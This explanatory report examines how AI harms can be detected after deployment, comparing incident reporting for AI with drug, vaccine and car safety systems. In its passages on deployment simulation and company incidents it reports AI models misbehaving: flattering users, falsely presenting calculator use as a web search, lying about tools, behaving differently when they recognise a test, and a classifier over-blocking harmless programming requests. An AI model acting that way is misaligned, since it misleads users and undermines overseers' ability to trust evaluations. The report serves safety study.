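Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must report each year how many miles the cars drove themselves. These reports make it possible to check which collisions the press misses. Federal rules also require crash reports, with a deadline of one day according to Gailmard and colleagues. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration extended the deadline to five days for serious crashes.

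Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's records with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. One of them, Sean McGregor, works for the organisation behind the database, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Press coverage was slow and patchy. News reports appeared a mean of 170 days after the event, and 57% of the months had no reported incidents. The mean probably overstates the usual delay, because a few articles about old crashes can raise it sharply. If the delays follow the lognormal distribution that the study's parameters suggest, half of the reports appeared within about 17 days. Even so, regulators could not rely on the press to alert them promptly.

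The two records also differed in when their counts rose and fell. From January 2019, the press reported at most four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the press reports by up to six months to allow for delay raised the correlation only to 0.20.

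The researchers then ran the same statistical search for lasting changes in the level of each series.

| Source | Months in which the level changed |
|---|---|
| Press | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| DMV | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Three of the DMV's five changes do not appear in the press record. The researchers attribute these to the pandemic's effect on testing and to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise in California in October 2023, after a serious accident.

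They also classified every month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to stages when the harm is common. The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The study gives the overlap as 85 months, but the dates it states cover only 74, so the exact percentages may be off. A small error would not change the finding that agreement was weak.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of press-reported incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles fell slightly. The researchers conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but a fall this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.27), so the data show only that there is no sign of a rising rate.

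Abraham and colleagues think that experts can learn more from the press record than an algorithm can. They read the articles and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is weak evidence, because they already knew the industry's history. It would be more persuasive if people who did not know that history could identify the same turning points.

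Without mileage, researchers need another measure of exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They concluded that the risk jumped in March 2022 and had stayed high since. But Mengesha and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, classified the trend in deepfake scams as unknown, because scammers do not declare what they are doing and nobody reports the failed attempts. The two questions are not identical, but the more cautious answer seems better, because a program's popularity is weak evidence of how many people its users tried to deceive.

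### Chatbots and self-harm

Several American families have sued chatbot companies after relatives, often teenagers, confided in a chatbot and then killed themselves. To find out whether this risk is growing, researchers have to estimate both the harm and the exposure, and the result depends heavily on how they define each.

Mengesha and colleagues defined exposure as conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm as those in which the chatbot also encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

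The news databases were of little use. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD's monitor contained one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but an AI model counted between 10,014 and 110,025 people affected in 2025. Nearly all of them came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that promote self-harm.

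The main estimate instead starts from a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025: about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied it to all chatbots. They put the number of American weekly users at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, so for a week in that December the calculation is

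243,000,000 × 0.0015 ≈ 365,000 people

OpenAI had also published test results for successive model versions. The researchers used these to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Adding up the months gives the totals below. The ranges reflect the researchers' assumed uncertainty, a factor of 1.5 in either direction for exposure and 2 for harm.

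| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million (2.7–6 million) | 12 million (8–18 million) | × 3 |
| Those with an undesirable response | 2.4 million (1.2–4.8 million) | 4 million (2–8 million) | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The estimated number of bad chatbot responses rose by about two-thirds, even though their share of all responses fell substantially. The rise in number is a reason to worry about scale, while the fall in share suggests that the companies' safeguards were working.

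The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. When they drew values at random from their ranges, this classification received a weight of only 58.6%. "Escalating", meaning that both are rising, received 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. The 0.15% comes from one company at one time, so the estimated growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. OpenAI's test used conversations chosen because they were challenging, and chatbots may respond better in ordinary ones, which would make both harm totals too high. The estimated improvement in 2025 also relies on OpenAI's tests of its own models. If the other companies' chatbots, with about 40% of users, did not improve at all, there would have been about 5.3 million undesirable responses in 2025, and the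 share would have fallen only to about 44%.

An average over all users can also hide a group that is getting worse. Most of the publicised deaths involved teenagers, and platforms where users talk to invented characters are popular with teenagers. The largest of these platforms, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers and these platforms separately.

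None of these figures measures deaths or injuries. A bad response may do no harm, and some users would have hurt themselves without a chatbot. To find out how many injuries chatbots cause, researchers would need the injury rate among similar people who do not use them, and an estimate of how many people chatbots have talked out of hurting themselves.

### From complaints to a pattern

Many people already complain about AI systems, but mostly on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that the complaints worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots, which Twitter's recommendation system then spread. At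 about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. That problem was harder to fix, and OpenAI made no comparable response.

The researchers propose permanent reporting systems, each tied to one AI product, in which someone is responsible for looking for patterns and acting on them. They support this by comparing two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or law that resulted. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is designed to find patterns, and it has led to the discovery of several vaccine side effects.

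Who runs the reporting system also matters. An AI company knows when it changed its model and can fix a fault directly, but it may ignore what it finds. An outside body can apply pressure but sees only the reports. A hospital that uses an AI product is somewhere in between. The researchers describe a hospital system that collects doctors' corrections to an AI tool for writing up appointments. These corrections could show, for example, that the tool often makes mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule.

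Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to test such reports as they arrive. Their method looks for groups of people who suffer more harm than others. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users, and it raises an alert if the first exceeds the second by some factor β. A group might simply report more readily, so the method has to allow for that. If the group reports at most b times as readily as the average user, then

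relative risk ≥ β / b

If a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and could be over-reporting by up to 25%, its true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

Like the weekly vaccine checks, the method needs a threshold that limits false alerts however often the reports are analyzed. One of the three versions tested works like a gambler betting that a group is over-represented. Each report from the group increases his money, and each report from anyone else reduces it. The method raises an alert if his money reaches 290 times his original stake. If the group is not over-represented, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alert is therefore at most 10%.

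The researchers tried this on real VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. Men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to be over-represented in every version of the test.

| Version of the test | Alert when β is 2 | Alert when β is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 34 reports (February 22, 2021) | 70 reports (March 30) |
| Exact | 69 reports (March 28) | 111 reports (April 20) |
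| Betting | 61 reports (March 23) | 80 reports (April 5) |

The FDA added a myocarditis warning to the mRNA vaccines' information sheets in late June 2021, so the test would apparently have been two to four months faster. But this comparison overstates the test's advantage. The researchers knew to look at myocarditis, and they acknowledge that in 2021 somebody would first have had to notice it in individual patients. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than other people, and the test does not subtract this background rate. An alert would have shown regulators which group to investigate, but not that the vaccine was the cause.

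The second test was closer to AI, since lenders often use algorithms to decide on mortgages. It used 183,000 rejected applications to three large American lenders in 2019 to search for groups whose members were rejected unusually often despite low debts. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. With β at 1.2, the betting version needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, and the groups it identified first had a true risk 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. With β at 1.8, it needed up to 16,425 reports.

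The approximate version was faster but less reliable. In one simulation where people with the worst finances were the most likely to complain, the first groups it identified had a true risk averaging only 1.05 times the normal level. Differences in how readily people complain can therefore produce a convincing alert about a group whose risk is barely above normal.

The method also requires knowing each group's share of all users. The CDC publishes approximate figures for vaccines, and American lenders must publish data on mortgage applicants. For chatbots, usually only the company has similar data.

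### The Stanford proposal and its critics

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University looked at 11 American reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and computer security, and at 21 studies of how well such systems work. They recommend requiring the leading AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model, and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily.

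The government would send each report to the agency that already handles that kind of harm, such as the FDA for medicine or NHTSA for cars, and publish anonymised data for researchers. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a summary of the same team's recommendations, adds that this would not necessarily need a new agency or large new spending, and that agencies could start small and expand.

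One objection is that nobody can say precisely what an AI failure is. If the categories are vague, companies will classify the same event differently, as GM did with its ignition switch, or leave it out. Gailmard and colleagues reply that the compulsory list should be short and precise, and that agencies should revise it regularly. Their model is California's data breach law, which the state has amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as fingerprints and other biometric data. But such a list can contain only harms that somebody has already imagined, so the system would depend on voluntary reports to find the others.

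The next problem is the volume of those voluntary reports. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users sent in one report a year, there would be 85,000 reports, more than the complaints one NHTSA employee had to screen in 2014. Gailmard and colleagues agree that weak reports can bury the serious ones, and they point out that the FDA's Sentinel System also began with a narrow focus. A narrow focus would limit the compulsory reports but hardly the voluntary ones. Statistical screening would help sort the voluntary reports, provided that each one names the product and the model version. Otherwise the agency would need many more people to read them.

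The researchers concede that a narrow list could also draw scarce money towards speculative dangers and away from existing ones such as bias. Even a perfect set of reports could not show how common a harm is unless developers also disclosed how often people use their models, and for what.

Companies may also stay silent because a report could become evidence against them in court. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting those that report promptly and honestly, unless they were wilfully negligent. Their precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots who report their own mistakes to it are protected from penalties such as losing their licence, and researchers see only anonymous reports.

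This protection would probably encourage an engineer or a small company that wants to do the right thing, but it would have less effect on a company that profits from hiding a defect. Takata and GM both concealed defects that the law required them to report, and in both cases outsiders obtained documents that revealed the truth. An agency that offers AI companies protection would therefore also need the power to inspect their records, and to use it.

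## What AI developers can detect in their own records

AI companies do not have to wait for users to report a failure, because their servers record what people asked and what the model answered. These logs are the closest thing in AI to the linked health records that the CDC and the FDA search for side effects. Both include people for whom nothing went wrong, so an analyst can calculate a rate without guessing how many cases went unreported. The logs can also record which model version wrote each reply, which a user who complains may not know.

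One advantage of health records over chat logs is that they show whether a patient later had a stroke. A chat log ends when the user closes the window, so it can show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication, but not whether they stopped. Developers can therefore use logs to measure bad replies but not injuries, and someone has to define a bad reply.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

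In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to use its logs before it releases a model, which it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
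3. Run an automated search of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each listed kind occurs. Another AI model does the grading, and its written instructions serve as the case definition. Freeze those instructions.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 from between August 2025 and March 2026. More than half were with GPT-5.4, the newest version, and the researchers used these mainly to check the forecasts. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with self-harm, reinforcing delusions, and inventing the results of a web search.

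The sample excluded business accounts, "temporary" chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. Someone with an embarrassing or dangerous question may well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could miss some of the conversations that matter most.

For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model version to the next. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual test predicted 7. Random guessing would get 12 or more right about once in 600 attempts.

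The gap between the two methods slightly overstates the replay's advantage. Three of the usual test's six misses were ties, because no version failed any of the test's extremism prompts, and nine of the 13 predictions were made after the fact. But the other four concerned GPT-5.4, whose results the researchers had not yet seen, and the replay got all four right.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Most forecasts fell within two to five times the real rate. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

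| Misbehaviour | Previous version | Forecast | Real rate | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Stating facts it had reason to doubt | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
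| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do sums while falsely presenting this as a search. It was forecast to almost disappear, but it tripled. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

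The replay's forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous version. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The replay did better where a forecast is most useful, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, so any difference had to come from the replay. Vaccine researchers similarly test a monitoring method on conditions that the vaccine cannot cause. Most of the largest errors came from the replay, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software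 behind ChatGPT. They have since changed it, but only a forecast for a later model can show whether that worked.

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table's figures are therefore blind forecasts, but not strictly pre-release ones.

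Replays are harder when a model can act, for instance by editing files or sending requests to other computers, because an unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. The researchers instead used another AI model to simulate the computer's responses, and tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A third model then had to pick the real session from a pair. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had a copy of the code and a record of past responses to draw on, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

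### How rare a failure a replay can find

A replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's conversations, the lowest rate at which it expected to notice one.

That threshold comes from the roughly 700,000 real conversations that the team checked after the release. The team assumed that its automated search would notice any kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 unknown kinds. It accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. If a misbehaviour should appear λ times on average, the chance of seeing it fewer than 10 times is

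e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This falls to 0.5% when λ is 20, so the threshold is

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000

The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. How reassuring that is depends on whether the software would notice something that happened in only ten of the 700,000 conversations it reads. The only evidence so far is one successful test on a replay of GPT-5.1, the version in which calculator hacking first appeared. The search would have exposed that problem before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, so the test doesn't show whether the search would catch a problem as rare as ten in 700,000.

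Developers only need to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI puts the detection limit for these at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The next table shows how well replaying one million conversations could detect rarer failures.

| The failure occurs once in | Chance of at least one case | Chance of ten or more cases | Conversations needed for a 99.5% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 700,000 |
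| 200,000 | 99% | 3% | 4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 9 million | 20 million |
| 10,000,000 | 10% | practically none | 200 million |

The bottom row is OpenAI's example of a failure that a replay would probably miss. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the rates for the skewed sample. That would help only if someone could guess which conversations those are.

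### Forecasting the worst request

For rarer failures, researchers can make use of the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same request. It may refuse at first and give a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth try. A tester who asks once sees only the refusal, but researchers can measure the chance of a harmful answer, which shows how close the model came to failing.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method for forecasting rare harmful responses from AI models. They measured the chance that each request in a test set would produce such a response, then used the trend among the riskiest requests to estimate the risk across a much larger number of requests. The method relies on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century.

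Suppose the riskiest of every 100 requests typically gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of every 1,000 once in 10,000 tries. These risks are 10^(−6) and 10^(−4). The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

| Requests | x | Risk of a harmful answer to the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
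| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but could still predict that among a million requests at least one would be quite dangerous. The real method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

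Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts underestimated the risk about a third of the time, so they leaned towards caution. Even with such a wide margin of error, a forecast can still help distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that may never happen.

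The experiments used at most 100,000 different requests, while a popular model receives billions. An AI model wrote all the requests, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as those in the test.

It is also expensive to measure a very small chance by asking the same question over and over, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one fixed sentence instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the chance of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal workings to make it more willing to misbehave, collected its answers, and then gave each harmful one a weight:

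weight = chance that the original model writes this answer / chance that the altered model writes it

The original model's risk is the average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the risk is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition.

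They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 5 in a trillion of answering a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the question asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the lower figure by repeating the question, but even if it is badly wrong, the risk for one phrasing is a poor guide to the risk for another.

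Angell and colleagues then used 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. They split the requests at random, so versions of the same question probably landed in both groups, and the risks of real users' requests would be harder to predict. Their method also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and so far they have tested it only on single replies from small models.

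*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took real users' messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. One explanation they give is that the test set may contain no examples of a rare kind of request, in which case the trend among the other requests gives no information about it. Drug trials that leave out pregnant women have the same problem.

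The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In two small experiments, this made the typical forecasting error roughly four to eight times smaller and also lowered the worst risk. The idea is interesting because a model that fails predictably is easier to manage, even if it fails just as often. But one experiment used a model built to be vulnerable and the other used a simple game with rare traps, and both are very different from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

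### When the model recognises the test

Unlike an airbag inflator, a language model can often tell when it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. To measure how often GPT-5.2 recognizes a test, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or judged.

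| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming or cheating | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | nearly 100% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The reasoning considers how overseers will judge the answer | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

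The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the chatbot or doing homework. The bottom two rows matter more because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. When the model's reasoning mentioned a test, the possibility of a test influenced its decisions more often in the scheming tests than in ordinary use.

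A good score on a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves with real users. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since the rates for them are close to those for real conversations. But replays can find only fairly common failures. To find rare and serious ones, developers still depend on test scenarios they write themselves, which a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

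### Faults that users noticed first

In three accounts, AI companies describe how faults got past their checks. The faults all affected many people and none was a one-in-a-million failure, which makes the delays in detecting them more worrying.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a flattering GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and by April 27, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear.

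Among other changes to the model's training, the update added a reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. That made the users' preference a poor measure of whether the new version was harmful. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results were positive. It has since called that the wrong decision and added tests for sycophancy.

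A replay could probably have measured the flattery beforehand, but only if someone had written the right grading instructions or the automated search had treated agreeableness as misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply at a time, although in early experiments they found little benefit from simulating more. Harm that builds up over weeks of conversation with a flattering model would be hard to detect this way.

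In August 2025, bugs occurred in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models, not in the models themselves. The first reduced the quality of some replies from August 5 to September 4, and two more appeared in late August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the first bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31.

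Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Drug regulators face a similar difficulty when doctors describe one harm in five ways, but here several faults looked like one vague decline. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

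Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from the following spring and traces a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced how long the model thought by default. On March 26, an update meant to save time began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. On April 16, a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

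Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual ones. A small rise in complaints is hard to see against the background rate. Neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults at first. Some staff were using a different build from the one customers had, and an unrelated experiment hid the memory bug. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop in performance.

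Anthropic's logs presumably contained many examples of the fault in both cases, but a bad answer does not stand out unless somebody compares it with a better one. Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions and to release riskier changes gradually, which gives engineers a comparison group because some users still have the old version.

### Who outside the company can look

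Outsiders mostly cannot see a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that developers usually cannot share users' private conversations with academics, safety organisations or each other. Outsiders see the rates a company chooses to publish. They normally cannot read a model's full reasoning, or use Angell and colleagues' method on a model whose internal workings are secret.

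Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with recent OpenAI models. The estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI replayed its own recent logs. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two or three years old and 3% of them contained only a greeting.

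WildChat was a much worse substitute for OpenAI's private data on failures linked to models that use tools or carry out tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A sample of 100,000 conversations is also too small to detect rare harms. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in it could still affect 1 conversation in 33,000. Showing that WildChat worked also required OpenAI's private data, so outsiders cannot check whether it works equally well for other companies' models.

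A regulator could instead have the AI company search its own records, as insurers and health systems do for the FDA's Sentinel System. The regulator could send the company instructions for grading conversations and receive only counts. Unlike insurers, which do not make the drugs whose harms they count, an AI company would be searching for faults in its own product. The regulator would therefore need to repeat some of the searches itself, on a sample of conversations that the company had not chosen.

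## Where the comparison between AI and drugs or cars fails

The case that Gailmard and colleagues make for an AI reporting system rests on an analogy with drugs and cars, and the analogy depends on five premises:

1. Regulators can count the harm. The cases resemble each other, and somebody knows roughly how much people use the product.
2. The product stays the same while reports accumulate.
3. Failures strike at random, so a tiny risk per use produces a thin scatter of victims.
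4. The number of people harmed before anyone notices the pattern is small enough for society to accept.
5. Once a regulator confirms the harm, someone can repair the product or take it away.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers similar questions about a different part of drug regulation, the approval of products before sale. It concludes that simply copying the approval process would suit the most advanced AI models poorly, though better tests and new institutions could improve the fit.

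### A conversation is not a dose

Everyone who gets a vaccine gets much the same thing, so 15 cases in 7.98 million doses is a meaningful rate. Chatbot conversations vary much more, from one question about a recipe to six hours of talk about suicide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can combine thousands of patients' experiences of a drug only because the drug and the experiences are similar enough to compare.

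Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a month, and in 100 of them it gives a parent a dangerously wrong dose for a child. The failure rate depends on what counts as exposure:

| Exposure counted as | Number a month | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Conversations about health | 50,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Questions about the dose of a drug | 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
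| Questions about a child's dose | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The company has good reason to publish the top row, but a parent needs the bottom row. Car regulators face a similar choice between counting cars and counting airbag firings, but airbag firings are easy to identify. Analysts have to judge which conversations are about health, and two analysts may disagree.

Many AI harms also lack a distinctive injury. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion and he dies of a heart attack, his death looks like that of anyone else who waited too long to get help. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Some problems, such as a tool that works less well for one group of patients, do not fit the usual reporting categories. A hospital that notices such a problem has no obvious way to tell other hospitals.

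Faulty code is harder still to trace. An AI model might write a program that loses one payment in 100,000. An engineer who found the mistake two years later would correct the line, probably without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it, or which model.

Dependence on a chatbot develops slowly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists it, along with the loss of skills and the replacement of human company, among the harms that only continuous monitoring can detect. It recommends separate baselines for each age group, because a jump in session length may be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents. But these harms are harder to attribute to a product than an unusual blood clot is, because, like heart attacks, they often occur for other reasons. Many teenagers were lonely before chatbots existed, so researchers would still disagree about what the chatbot had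 caused, even with a good baseline.

Merck's trials settled the same argument about rofecoxib, and AI companies could run experiments too. For example, a company could give a random half of its users a version that discourages very long sessions, then ask both halves how they are doing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that researchers can establish the effect of an AI system without knowing how it works, as they do with drugs. Counting fails for slow and ordinary harms, but works well when the failure is visible in the reply, such as instructions for making a weapon.

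### Versions that change before the reports arrive

A drug normally has the same ingredients today as it did ten years ago. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* describes AI systems as "dynamic and context-sensitive" and therefore warns against pushing the drug analogy too far. Among the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the harm was four years, whereas OpenAI's replay study covered four versions of GPT-5 in about seven months.

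A model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it three days later, and brought it back on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the restored product had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The new classifier blocked harmless programming requests more often than the old one, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Anyone analysing complaints about "Fable 5" from that summer would have to separate two sets of safeguards and two models.

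Other companies then build products on the same model by adding their own instructions, connecting it to their software, or training it further. Carpenter and Ezell note that each of these steps can change the risk, which leaves regulators unsure what counts as a new product and how far a finding about one product applies to another. The firm that makes the changes may also know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

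Heavy use partly makes up for the short life of each version. If a model answers a billion requests a day, fails once per million requests, and is replaced after 90 days, it will fail 90,000 times. Even if users report only one failure in 1,000, there will be 90 reports, far more than the six cases that led US regulators to pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But if the failure occurs only when the model runs with one shop's instructions, and that shop's customers send 50,000 requests a day, the model will fail four or five times in 90 days, and probably nobody will report it.

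Regulators could pool data from successive versions of an AI model. They already have to judge flu vaccines, whose composition changes most years. But pooling assumes that each version fails in much the same way as the last, which was not true of GPT-5.4's fake web searches.

### Copies that share a flaw

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that harm to one user is independent of harm to another. This was roughly true of the clotting syndrome, which depended on a chance mutation in each patient. Takata's inflators shared a bad design, but each one aged at its own pace. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that causes one to fail will probably cause the others to fail too.

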